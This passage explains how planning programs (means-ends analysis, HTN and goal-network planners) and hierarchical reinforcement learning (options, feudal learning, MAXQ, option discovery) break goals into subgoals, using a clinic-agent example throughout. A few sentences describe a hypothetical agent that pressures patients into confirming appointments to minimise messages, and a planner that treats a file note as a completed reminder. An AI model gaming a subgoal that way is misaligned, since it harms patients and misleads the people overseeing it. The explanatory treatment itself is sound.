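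If the inference is right, the gap should be widest when the caller is new or the phones keep failing, and should narrow as the calls become routine. But it might not close, because the caller could shift attention from the details to a goal the manager never had in mind, such as clearing the list before lunch. A researcher could test this by having the manager and the caller rate the same set of descriptions in a good week and in a bad one. The researcher would have to keep the ratings private, since a caller who expected the manager to read them might well describe the work in the manager's terms.

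## How do planning programs break a goal into subgoals written by their designers?

A staff member phoning patients can switch from one description of the work to another without noticing. A planning program works out a sequence of actions before anyone carries it out. The program's goals and subgoals are written down, so we can check where each one came from.

From 1957, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw developed one of the first planning programs, the General Problem Solver. Its central technique was means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operator (an available action) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator has preconditions that don't yet hold, they become the next goals, and the program repeats the process for them.

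If a patient is at home and should be at the clinic, the difference is in location, which taking a taxi can reduce. But a taxi has to be at her door first, so getting one there becomes a goal. She could phone for one, but her phone is flat, so charging it becomes a goal too. No programmer wrote "charge the phone" as a step in this trip, but programmers did write each operator's preconditions and the table showing which operators reduce which differences.

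In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Pollock traces this backward reasoning to Aristotle. In his version, if doing A in circumstances C would achieve G, then a planner with the goal G adopts C as a subgoal. His plans also contain "causal links", which record the subgoal each step serves and the later step that subgoal makes possible. These links amount to Anscombe's in-order-to series in a form a program can use, for example to repair a plan when a step fails.

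Working backwards is harder when a goal has several parts, because the plan for one part can spoil the plan for another. *Planning and Problem Solving* (Cohen, 1982) gives the example of painting a ladder and a ceiling, where a planner that paints the ladder first has nothing dry to stand on while painting the ceiling. Some early programs assumed that subgoals were independent, put them in an arbitrary order and fixed any conflicts afterwards. Trying every order instead soon becomes impractical, since ten actions can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

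### From one step to many

Sacerdoti's *A Structure for Plans and Behavior* (1975) describes a different approach, used in a set of programs called NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies). NOAH starts with a one-step plan, essentially "solve the given goal", and replaces vague steps with more detailed ones. For the painting job, the first expansion gives two steps, painting the ladder and painting the ceiling, in no particular order. The next adds getting the paint and, for the ceiling, getting the ladder. NOAH can detect only at this level that wet paint on the ladder would get in the way, so it then puts the ceiling first. Sacerdoti's *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (1975) points out that although people usually carry out plans one step at a time, a plan need not fix the order of its steps until there is a reason to.

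Cohen distinguishes two senses in which planning can be hierarchical. In the first, subgoals are nested inside goals, as they are in almost every plan, including plans made by means-ends analysis. In the second, which also applies to NOAH, the program keeps several versions of the whole plan, from vague to detailed. NOAH was meant to guide people through practical jobs, and it could give a skilled worker a brief instruction and a beginner the steps beneath it. Action identification theory similarly holds that novices tend to think about their work at a lower level. But NOAH could only give instructions from actions that its designers had defined in advance.

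### Tasks and methods

NOAH was an early example of hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) defined this approach precisely. A primitive task is an action that the executor can carry out directly. A compound task, such as travelling to New York, takes several tasks. A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints, such as which task must come first or what must be true between two of them. A method pairs a compound task with a task network that would accomplish it, and a compound task can have any number of methods.

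The planner picks a compound task, replaces it with the network from one of that task's methods, and repeats this until only primitive tasks are left. Then it looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints and allows each action to be carried out when its turn comes.

Suppose the patient has $20 and a charged phone. The two tasks are to travel from home to the clinic and then to check in. The designer has written two methods for travelling. The taxi method is to call a taxi, ride in it and pay the driver $15. The bus method is to get a ticket and walk to stop A, in either order, then ride to stop B and walk to the clinic. Getting a ticket is itself a compound task, and its only method is to buy one by phone for $3. In the trace below, "<" means "before", and the tasks in braces can come in either order.

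```
Start    travel(home, clinic) < check in

Taxi 1   call taxi < ride taxi < pay driver < check in

Bus 1    {get ticket, walk to A} < ride bus to B
         < walk to clinic < check in

Bus 2    {buy ticket by phone, walk to A} < ride bus to B
         < walk to clinic < check in
```

The taxi method needs one expansion and gives one plan. The bus method needs two expansions and gives two plans, because the patient can buy the ticket before or after walking to the stop. In every plan, the original constraint that she travels before she checks in applies to all the steps of the journey. She arrives with $5 left if she takes the taxi and $17 if she takes the bus.

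Now suppose she also has a bicycle, and the program's list of actions includes cycling from home to the clinic. She could cycle there, check in and still have all $20. But neither method includes cycling, so the planner will never produce this plan. If she had only $2, it would report that there was no way to get to her appointment.

This follows from what counts as a solution. Leaving out the starting state and the list of actions and methods, which stay the same throughout, Erol and colleagues define the solutions of a network $d$ in stages:

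$$sol_1(d) = comp(d), \qquad sol_{n+1}(d) = sol_n(d) \cup \bigcup_{d' \in red(d)} sol_n(d')$$

Here $comp(d)$ is the set of workable orderings of $d$, which is empty if any compound task remains, and $red(d)$ is the set of networks that one expansion of $d$ can produce. For the patient with $20, $sol_1$ is empty, $sol_2$ contains the taxi plan, and $sol_3$ adds the two bus plans. Later stages add no plans, so cycling never appears. The planner chooses between the taxi and the bus, but the designer has already decided that waiting at a bus stop can be one of the patient's ends and that cycling cannot.

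### Reaching the goal is not enough

A classical planner, such as the STRIPS program of 1971, would accept the bicycle. It has a list of actions, with the preconditions and effects of each, and any possible sequence of these actions that makes the goal true is a solution. *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems* (Tang and Bercher, 2026) also requires the final state to satisfy the goal, but the plan must still come from the methods.

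There are good reasons for this demand. Erol and colleagues imagine someone who wants to be in New York and could drive there, but has no driver's licence. A classical planner might produce a plan that includes driving lessons. A designer who finds that unacceptable can write the driving method so that it applies only if she already has a licence. Some tasks are also hard to express as a final state. A round trip to New York ends where it began, and someone asked to build a house could reach the state of having one by buying it.

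A decomposition can therefore limit an executor's discretion in a way that a target alone cannot. If the clinic used an HTN planner whose only methods for reducing missed appointments were reminders and evening sessions, and neither method included removing patients from the books, no plan would remove them, whatever target the manager set. But she wouldn't have chosen that limit herself unless she had written or approved the methods. A software company's designers might have chosen it years earlier, for a different clinic. They might also have left out something useful, such as help with transport, because they never thought of it.

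A task's name can also be misleading. *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning* (Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues, 2012) points out that a task's meaning in the planner SHOP depends entirely on the methods that match it. If the only method for "remind patient" adds a note to the patient's file, the planner will treat the task as done when the note is there, even if nobody has contacted the patient. Designers can guard against this by adding a condition on what must be true afterwards, but they have to know which condition matters.

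Even experts make mistakes when they turn goals into tasks. A common one is to translate "achieve X and Y" as "achieve X, then achieve Y", but achieving Y may undo X. In 2000 the organisers of the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP after an incorrect translation caused it to return a wrong answer. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that writing methods is also slow. Researchers have therefore developed ways to learn methods from data, and language models now write decompositions too.

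### What methods can express

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than STRIPS-style planning, at least when neither uses function symbols, which could generate endlessly many objects. Methods therefore do more than speed up the search, which is all some researchers had thought they did. Erol and colleagues compared the sets of plans each kind of planning can describe to formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by rules. A STRIPS problem has a finite number of states, so its solutions always form a regular language, the kind a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. HTN methods can also generate context-free languages, which allow unlimited nesting.

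Suppose a clinic wants every plan to free some number of slots and then offer exactly that many to waiting patients. A designer could write one method for the task "reallocate" that frees a slot, reallocates again and then offers a slot, and another that does nothing. Together they generate plans with one of each action, two of each and so on, without limit. No STRIPS problem has exactly these plans as its solutions, because a fixed list of facts can't represent an unlimited count of freed slots. So methods can restrict how a goal is reached in ways that no choice of final goal and simple actions could reproduce.

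But HTN planning doesn't force designers to impose such rules. Erol and colleagues also show how to turn any STRIPS problem into an HTN problem. The designer writes one method for each action, which performs the action and then returns to the same compound task, and one more method that stops. The planner can then produce any possible sequence of actions, and a constraint on the final state requires the plan to achieve the original goal. Designers can therefore use methods to choose almost all of the subgoals or almost none.

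Erol and colleagues proved that, with this extra expressive power, no algorithm can always tell whether an HTN problem has a solution, even if every method lists at most two tasks in a fixed order. Their proof takes two context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings, turns each into a set of methods, and makes the actions from the two sets alternate. Each action from the first grammar leaves a marker for a letter, and the next action from the second must pick up a marker for the same letter. A complete plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same string, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars.

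The problem is semi-decidable, so a systematic search will eventually find a plan if there is one but may run forever if there isn't. A designer may therefore have no general way to tell whether a set of methods allows any plan the executor can carry out. The patient's journey doesn't have this difficulty, because none of its methods leads back to the task it started from. Erol and colleagues show that the question is always decidable for such hierarchies, and also when tasks must be done strictly one after another.

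It can be hard to tell which planning problems are decidable. Tang and Bercher start from problems in which each network has at most one compound task, which must come last. Deciding whether such a problem has a plan takes memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The same is true if the initial network can take any form, or if some methods can put the compound task first. But allowing both makes the problem undecidable. These are worst-case results, and many practical planners avoid the difficult cases. The results also concern only whether a plan exists, so a set of methods could pass every such test and still produce only bad plans.

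### Subgoals without a fixed route

Designers can also specify what each stage should achieve and leave the planner more choice in how to achieve it. In the hierarchical goal networks of Shivashankar and colleagues, a method lists subgoals (conditions that should become true) instead of tasks. The planner can then use any method or action that is possible and makes part of the current subgoal true without making another part false.

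For the patient, the designer might write a method with two subgoals, first being at the clinic and then having checked in. Cycling achieves the first, so the planner can use the bicycle even though no method mentions it. The planner couldn't work out the bus journey without a method that made having a ticket a subgoal, because buying a ticket doesn't put her at the clinic. Any plan it finds reaches the stated goal, so a note in a file couldn't count as a reminder unless the designer had described the goal wrongly.

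In experiments on five kinds of problem, the goal-based descriptions were on average about half as long as those for SHOP2, SHOP's successor, and gave similar planning times and plan lengths. But goal networks don't always leave the planner more freedom. Shivashankar and colleagues proved that goal networks are as expressive as HTNs in which tasks follow a fixed order. In their proof, they added artificial facts to mark each task as finished, and a designer could use the same method to prescribe a route step by step.

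Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues' *The GoDeL Planning System* describes a later planner that relies even less on its designers. Its methods guide the search but do not define what counts as a solution. GoDeL tries the methods first. If they fail, it looks for landmarks, facts that must become true in every successful plan, and uses them as subgoals. If that fails too, it chains together any possible actions. The table shows the average share of each plan that came from this chaining when the designers supplied a complete, moderate or small set of methods.

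| Type of problem | Complete set | Moderate set | Small set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Restacking blocks | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Depots (a mixture of the two) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

In the test that gave the second zero for packages, the designers had removed the method for deliveries between cities, and GoDeL inferred the missing subgoals from landmarks. With only the method for deliveries within one city, its plans were nearly twice as long as with the complete set of methods and took almost ten times as long to find.

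### When a vague plan has to be undone

All these planners save effort if they can settle the main steps first and fill in the details later. Suppose a plan needs nine actions, with five choices at each point. A direct search could have to consider $5^9$ sequences, about two million. If the planner first finds an abstract plan of three steps and then replaces each step with three actions, it considers only $5^3 + 3 \times 5^3 = 500$ sequences.

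This calculation assumes that the planner can fill in each step separately and never has to abandon the abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang study the second assumption in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a detailed one by adding steps.

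The patient's journey loses this property if she also has to buy medicine for $10 after checking in. If the abstract level ignores money, "take a taxi, check in, buy medicine" is a good plan at that level. At the detailed level, she can afford the taxi or the medicine but not both, because the taxi leaves her with only $5. If she can't get more money, no added step will make the plan work. The planner has to go back and replace the taxi with the bus, which leaves her with $7 after she has bought the medicine. If her insurer paid for the taxi, the first plan would work.

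Bacchus and Yang found that hierarchies made planning more efficient only when most abstract plans could be completed, and sometimes made it slower when they couldn't. They call the property a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice", but give a test that can establish it for some hierarchies. When an abstraction is sound in the sense of *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024), a planner can fill in the steps one at a time, choosing each refinement independently, and is still guaranteed to reach the goal. The guarantee covers only the stated goal, so the choices may still differ in cost or in their effects on other people.

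The clinic manager could face the patient's problem on a larger scale. Suppose she approves a plan to phone every unconfirmed patient and open two evenings a week, and the agent then finds that both need the same receptionist at the same time. It can't keep both parts of the plan unless she hires somebody. It also can't work out from her 10% target which part to drop, so it has to ask her or make a choice that she thought she had already made.

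## How does hierarchical reinforcement learning make a subgoal into an end?

A planner needs a description of what each action does, but a program can also learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action. From this experience it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that should maximize its total reward.

The designer sets the top-level goal by choosing the reward. A robot rewarded only for reaching a charger at the far end of a building may wander for a very long time before it gets its first reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is meant to shorten this search by adding larger units of behaviour, such as leaving a room.

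Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a triple $(I, \pi, \beta)$. $I$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi$ is the policy it follows, and $\beta$ gives the probability that it stops in each state. For an option called "open the door", $I$ contains the states with a door, $\pi$ reaches for the knob and turns it, and $\beta$ is 1 once the door is open. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step.

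Nothing in the triple is a goal, and an engineer could write $\pi$ by hand. If a program is to learn $\pi$, it needs some measure of success. Sutton and colleagues therefore give each state $s'$ in which the option can stop a subgoal value, $g(s')$. For an option that starts in state $s$ and stops $k$ steps later, the program learns to maximise

$$V_g(s) = E\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{k} g(s')\right]$$

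where each $r$ is an ordinary reward received along the way and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. In one example, a program moves around a set of rooms joined by hallways. An option for reaching a particular hallway has a subgoal value of 1 there and 0 at the room's other hallway. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no other rewards and moves that always succeed, a square three moves from the right hallway is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

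The sum of rewards stops when the option ends. Costs on the way to the hallway can still affect what the policy learns, but nothing beyond the hallway can, so the policy works as if reaching the hallway were its whole purpose. When Sutton and colleagues tested this, they set all the ordinary rewards to zero and put no goal in the building. The program moved at random and still learned accurate values for reaching each hallway, so the hallways were ends even though there was no larger goal for them to serve.

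*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, likewise distinguishes an option's reward from the environment's reward. In its example, a robot gets a positive signal whenever it is holding an object, and so learns to grasp. A separate high-level policy learns when grasping is useful for the task. The program therefore learns how to grasp and whether to grasp from different rewards. Someone still has to pick grasping, or the hallways, as a subgoal. Sutton and colleagues picked the hallways themselves and left open where subgoals should come from in general. Later work on discovering options takes up that question.

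### Rewarding obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) separates the levels more completely. It arranges several learning programs in a hierarchy of "managers" and "sub-managers". Each manager sets a task for the sub-manager below it and rewards or punishes it for the result. Only the programs at the bottom act on the world.

One of the arrangement's two principles is "reward hiding", which means that a sub-manager gets its reward for doing what its manager ordered, whether or not this helps the manager. Suppose a manager has to find a goal in a maze and mistakenly orders a move east when the goal is to the south. The sub-manager gets a reward for going east but nothing for going south, even if it finds the goal there.

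Under "information hiding", each level has only the detail it needs. A sub-manager has no information about the task its manager received, and the manager's superior has none about how the manager divided that task. Each program's inputs therefore contain only one link of Anscombe's in-order-to series, the order from directly above.

The same order is a means at one level and an end at the next, much as Simon's rule requires. The manager learns to give the order only if it tends to bring the manager a reward, but the sub-manager learns to carry it out whether or not it does. This helps early in training, because the lower levels can become good at moving around before the system has ever reached the top-level goal.

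Dayan and Hinton tried the system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then divided each quarter again, and so on. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search of the current area. The feudal system was slower at first than a standard learner with no hierarchy, because many of its moves did not carry out any order, but it then became much faster. When the researchers moved the goal, the system was again slow to give up searching the old place, but then explored efficiently. They had made little effort to tune either program, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

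By the end, the feudal system could also make large moves that didn't help it reach the current goal, such as going east from one particular quarter to the next. Learning these moves is wasteful unless the goal may change. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge another drawback: a sub-manager with information about the task two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. A receptionist who knows why the clinic wants her to ring patients can skip one who is already in the waiting room. But if every level had all the information, each would have to solve a problem as large as the original one, and the hierarchy would no longer save any work.

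### The nearer door

Feudal learning works well only if the easiest way to carry out an order also suits the level above. MAXQ, first published in 1998, can be used to identify exactly when that fails. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008), a programmer divides a task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a "pseudo-reward" for how desirable each possible ending is. The program then learns a policy for every subtask.

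His main example is a taxi that collects a passenger and takes her to a destination. Each action costs 1, and a successful delivery earns 20. If the passenger is one square away and her destination is seven squares from there, the taxi makes one move, picks her up, makes seven more moves and puts her down. The total is $20 - 10 = 10$. MAXQ splits this total between the subtask "get the passenger" and everything that follows it:

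$$Q(\text{whole task}, \text{get}) = V(\text{get}) + C(\text{whole task}, \text{get}) = -2 + 12 = 10$$

$V$ is the value of the subtask itself, and $C$ is the value of completing the whole task afterwards. The policy for getting the passenger is optimized only for $V$, which is −2 here. It doesn't take her destination into account, but this does no harm because the subtask can end in only one way, with the passenger in the taxi at the place where she was waiting. The way of getting her with the highest $V$ is therefore also best for the whole journey.

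A subtask that can end in two ways is riskier. In another of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, and each move carries a penalty of 1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts five moves from the upper door and three from the lower one.

| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
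|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |

If the programmer gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0, the subtask "leave the room" has a value of −3 through the lower door and −5 through the upper one. Its policy therefore takes the lower door, and the policy for the second room takes the shortest path from there. Both policies are optimal for their own subtasks, but the robot needs nine moves when seven would have been enough.

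Dietterich calls this result recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of all the policies that fit the programmer's hierarchy. Here that policy uses the upper door. The robot still leaves the room and then goes to the goal, as the hierarchy requires, but it does worse on the first subtask in order to do better on the second.

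The programmer can correct the choice by giving each door a pseudo-reward equal to the value of the rest of the journey, −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. The upper door is then worth $-5 - 2 = -7$ and the lower door $-3 - 6 = -9$, so the policy for leaving the room correctly takes the upper door. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, October 2026) describes designs with and without this reward in a single framework. A lower task that receives no reward for where it ends is "feudal", or independent of the value of the task above. If it receives that ending's value in the higher task, improving the lower policy also serves the higher task.

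A subgoal therefore becomes more of an end in itself the less its reward accounts for what comes next. When the reward is 0 at both doors, the policy is optimized only for leaving the room, whereas rewards of −2 and −6 make the same subtask a means to what comes after.

The second arrangement is not always better. The programmer has to know the values of the doors, or the program has to estimate them, which can take as much work as solving the whole problem without a hierarchy. The values also depend on where the goal is. If the goal moves next to the lower door, the policy trained on −2 and −6 may go the wrong way, whereas the policy trained on zeros still leaves the room as quickly as possible. Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it lets a program learn a subtask once and use it in many settings. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points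 out that a MAXQ designer can choose between the two arrangements for each subtask by deciding whether to include facts such as the destination in the subtask's inputs.

A similar choice could arise with the clinic's agent if one part of it learned to settle each appointment in as few messages as possible. An appointment might count as settled once the patient confirms or reschedules it. If confirming takes one message and rescheduling takes three, this part would learn to push for confirmation, even from a patient who has no lift that day. Training it on the final attendance record as well would discourage this, but it would then have to wait days to find out whether each exchange had worked.

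A badly defined subtask can also prevent the whole task from finishing. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer defines the second room's subtask as complete when the robot reaches the goal or, as in the first room, leaves the room. From most squares in the second room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it and starts the first subtask again. It repeats this forever, succeeding at each subtask without finishing the task. Counting only the goal as success in the second room fixes this error, but Dietterich found such errors easy to make.

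### The cost of finishing

Even with well-chosen subgoals, a program can lose reward by always completing them before moving on. In another of Sutton and colleagues' examples, a program crosses an open space using options that each lead to one of seven landmarks, the last of which is the goal. Going all the way to each landmark in turn takes 600 steps, about 41% more than the shortest route, which takes 425.

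Sutton and colleagues reduce this loss by letting the program interrupt an option. At each step, the program compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if continuing is worth less. They proved that interruption never lowers the expected total reward, and that it raises that reward wherever there is some chance of a switch. In the landmark example, the program cuts the corners and arrives after 474 steps.

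In a second example, a program pushes a weight along a line from 0 to 2. One option brings the weight to rest at 1, and another, which can start anywhere beyond 0.5, brings it to rest at 2. If the program has to finish the first option, it slows the weight almost to a stop at 1, though the task doesn't require a stop there, and takes more than 200 steps. If it can interrupt the first option to switch to the second, it takes 121 steps.

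Liu and Jing add that commitment can affect what a program learns to choose. In their main example, a robot can reach a goal by a left route of 12 moves or a right route of 14. At one point on each route, the robot has a 50% chance of jumping forward, by two squares on the left or eight on the right. A high-level policy picks subgoals five squares away, and a low-level policy moves the robot to them.

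If the robot has to finish every subgoal, the jumps are useless, because the robot walks back whenever a jump takes it past its subgoal. The table gives the average number of moves to the goal, by how the high-level policy was trained and how the robot then uses it.

| | Robot finishes each subgoal | Robot chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained for finishing | 12 | 11 |
| Policy trained for choosing again | 14 | 8 |

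A policy trained to finish its subgoals takes the left route, which is shorter without jumps. If the robot can then choose again at every step, the jump on the left saves it two moves half the time, for an average of 11. A policy trained to choose again at every step goes right. The robot reaches the jumping point in one move, spends two more on average going back to try again, and needs five after the jump, for an average of eight. If the robot then has to finish its subgoals, this policy gives the worst result of all.

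Commitment therefore adds four moves in total ($12 - 8$), and giving the robot more freedom after training can save only one of them. The other three remain because training made the left route look better. A principal who saw only the finished policy might conclude that the goal itself required the left route.

Liu and Jing proved that these four results, from 8 to 14, keep the same order in every two-level hierarchy, though some may be equal. They assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that training finds the best high-level policy while the low-level policies stay fixed. In deeper hierarchies, choosing again at every step can make the result worse, because the middle levels may pursue different rewards from the top level. They show that this can't happen if each lower task uses only subtasks that the higher task could also call directly.

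They also measured the losses in a simulated building with four rooms, using programs that learned their own options. In one version, the programs had four options and a third of moves could go astray. They took 48.8 steps on average when they finished each option and 41.8 when they chose again at every step. Programs trained for this second way of choosing took 16.5. Choosing again at every step and training for it each reduced the average in all twelve versions of the building, although results within some versions varied widely.

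The benefit was less consistent in robot simulations. Choosing again raised the success rate on a navigation task with random disturbances from 49.1% to 72.1%, but on three other tasks the gain was only two or three percentage points. In a separate test with a simulated running robot, the improvements of 0.5% and 7.4% were small compared with the variation between runs. Commitment seems to do the most harm when chance events often change which subgoal is best. A clinic agent would have the same problem if it kept phoning patients about Thursday's appointments after a snowstorm had closed the clinic.

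Committing to a subgoal also helps during training, which the table doesn't show. Liu and Jing found that programs learned less well when they chose their subgoals again at every step from the start of training. Frequent interruptions stop the lower levels from completing their attempts, so the program learns less about how to reach each subgoal. Liu and Jing therefore recommend finishing subgoals while collecting experience and choosing again at every step once training is over.

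### What a fixed set of options leaves out

Interruption lets a program leave an option early, but it doesn't add behaviour that none of the options contain. Klissarov and colleagues point out that single actions can always express the best policy, whereas a fixed set of options may exclude it. In their example, a robot has a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from learning the movements itself, but it may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. Similarly, the bicycle in the planning example was missing because the designer had written no method that used it.

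A designer can add the single actions back to the list of choices. According to Dietterich, Sutton and colleagues proved that learning then leads to the best overall policy, but the options may no longer speed up learning and can even slow it down.

Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how much reward a program earns, how much experience it needs and how much computing it uses. In a large environment, finding the best policy is often impractical, so a decent policy that the program can learn quickly may be more useful. Following an option until it ends also saves computing, because the program doesn't have to reconsider its choice at every step. They compare this to the trade-off made by programmers, who mostly use high-level languages even though a program written in machine instructions could run faster.

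Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a useful hierarchy can take more experience and computing than solving the task without one. The effort is easier to justify if the resulting options will serve many tasks, so designers have a reason to settle on a set of options before they know which top-level goals those options will be used for.

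## How can a learning system find subgoals that nobody gave it?

A designer who doesn't yet know the tasks can leave the program to build its own options. In option discovery, an algorithm constructs a set of options, deciding where each one can start, how it acts and when it stops. Klissarov and colleagues divide this work into choosing an objective for each option, such as reaching a certain doorway, and then learning a policy that achieves it. Sutton and colleagues' program did only the second part, because the researchers had already picked the hallways as objectives. Methods for the first part differ mainly in their criterion for a good subgoal.

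### Places that many routes pass through

One early way to find subgoals is to look for bottlenecks, small sets of states that a program must pass through to reach a larger region. Going through a doorway is a bottleneck, and so is getting the key that opens the later levels of a game. In 2001 McGovern and Barto looked for bottlenecks by comparing successful attempts at a task with failed ones. A state scores well on their measure, diverse density, if it tends to occur in the successes and not in the failures.

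A clinic agent could do the same with its records of kept and missed appointments, and "patient has confirmed" would probably score well. But the patients who confirm may mostly be people who were coming anyway, in which case the agent would have adopted a subgoal that is correlated with attendance but doesn't help cause it.

Later methods did without the labels "success" and "failure". They treat the environment as a graph in which each state is a node and each possible move is an edge. Şimşek and Barto (2008) scored each state $v$ by its betweenness:

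$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t,\; s,t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. If every weight $w_{st}$ is 1, the score depends only on the layout. Şimşek and Barto set each weight to the reward the program could expect on the way from $s$ to $t$, so their score also depends on the task.

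### The slow directions of a map

Spectral methods use the same graph but look for large-scale directions in it. Suppose a robot moves around two small rooms, where # is a wall and X is the doorway:

```
A  B  #  E  F
C  D  X  G  H
```

A spectral method gives each square $i$ a number $u_i$ so that neighbouring squares get similar numbers. It minimises the sum of $(u_i - u_j)^2$ over all pairs of neighbours, with the average fixed at zero and the overall size fixed so that the numbers can't all be zero. The solution is an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $W$ records which squares are neighbours and $D$ records how many neighbours each square has. The method uses the second-smallest eigenvalue because the eigenvector for the smallest gives every square the same number. The table shows the solution, scaled so that the largest number is 1, alongside each square's betweenness.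 Betweenness is calculated with all weights set to 1 and each pair of squares counted once.

| Squares | Betweenness | Number from the eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B, C | 3 | 0.91 |
| D | 15.5 | 0.64 |
| X (doorway) | 16 | 0 |
| G | 15.5 | −0.64 |
| E, H | 3 | −0.91 |
| F | 0.5 | −1.00 |

The doorway has the highest betweenness because all 16 pairs of squares in different rooms are connected only through it. (The margin is thin. If each room were three squares by three, the square next to the doorway would narrowly beat it.)

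Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned such numbers into rewards. A move from $s$ to $s'$ gives a reward of $u_{s'} - u_s$, and the option stops where no further move would give a positive reward. Stepping from X to D gives 0.64 and stepping from B to A gives 0.09, but any move away from A gives −0.09, so the option ends at A. Reversing the signs produces a second option, which ends at F. The robot passes through the doorway on the way, but it is neither option's subgoal.

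Suppose the robot starts at C and its charger is at H. An option for reaching the doorway takes two moves and leaves two more to the charger. An option for reaching F takes five moves if the robot finishes it, and the robot must then go back one to reach the charger. If the charger were at F, the robot could reach it with a single decision by choosing the option for F. The task didn't affect either choice of subgoal, because neither calculation included the charger.

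Machado and colleagues found the same contrast in a larger building with four rooms. Their first spectral options ended in places such as the corner of a room, and only the fifth ended at a doorway. They also measured how long a robot choosing at random would take to get from one random square to another. Adding only doorway options lengthened this time, because the robot kept going from door to door and seldom explored the rooms. The first few spectral options also lengthened it, and only larger sets made it shorter. When the robot had to learn to reach a goal, 64 options worked best.

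A more formal argument for the far corners comes from a 2019 result by Jinnai and others, reported by Klissarov and colleagues, about how long a random walk takes to visit every state. An option linking the two states at the extremes of the second eigenvector, A and F in the small grid, effectively reduces an upper bound on that time. Solway and others gave a formal argument for doorways in 2014, showing that hierarchies aligned with bottlenecks can make learning more efficient across a family of tasks. The two criteria may therefore disagree because they are good for different things.

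### Skills that end where the next can begin

Skill chaining starts from the goal and works backwards. The robot first learns an option that reaches the charger, and also learns which squares that option usually succeeds from. This region becomes the subgoal of a second option, and so on until one of the regions contains the starting square. If the first option is reliable from anywhere in the right-hand room, the second option's subgoal is to get into that room, which differs from the subgoals that the first two criteria gave for the same grid.

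This resembles the backward planning Pollock described, in which the circumstances required for an action become the next subgoal. But Pollock's planner requires knowledge of those circumstances, whereas a skill-chaining program estimates them from its own successes and failures. The estimate can go wrong early in training. If an option fails from some square because its policy is still poor, the program tries it there less often and so gets less of the experience that would improve it. Over time the regions can shrink until the options are hardly usable. Klissarov and colleagues describe a remedy that favors trying an option from squares where its policy is likely to improve.

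The program must also reach the goal at least once before it can chain back from it, so it needs either demonstrations or a separate way of exploring. But each subgoal does come from the top-level goal, because the program adopted it to make the next step possible.

### Skills that leave different results

Other methods reward a program for being able to bring about many different outcomes. This is the idea of empowerment, which measures how much control a program has over what happens next. Variational Intrinsic Control, a method by Gregor and others, gives each skill a label $z$ and maximises the mutual information between the label and the state $s_f$ in which the skill ends, given the starting state $s_0$:

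$$I(z; s_f \mid s_0) = H(z \mid s_0) - H(z \mid s_f, s_0)$$

$H$ is uncertainty, measured here in bits. Suppose a program has four skills and picks each equally often, so the first term is 2 bits. If every skill ends in a different square, you can tell from the final square which skill was running, so the second term is 0 and the score is 2 bits. If two of the skills always end in the same square, one bit of uncertainty remains half the time, so the second term is 0.5 and the score is 1.5 bits. If all four end in the same square, the score is 0.

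The second term is too hard to calculate exactly, so the program trains another network to predict the skill from the outcome. A successor, Diversity Is All You Need (2019), predicts the skill from every state it visits. It rewards a skill in each state $s$ by $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $q$ is the network's probability for the correct label and $p$ is how often the program picks that skill. With four equally frequent skills, a perfect prediction gives a reward of 2 bits, and a prediction no better than chance gives 0.

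In the two-room grid, four skills that end in A, B, C and D score the full 2 bits, the same as four skills spread across both rooms. A robot with only four skills therefore has no reason to go through the doorway. Klissarov and colleagues report that skills found this way tend to cover only a small area, and that later methods address this by favouring larger changes of state.

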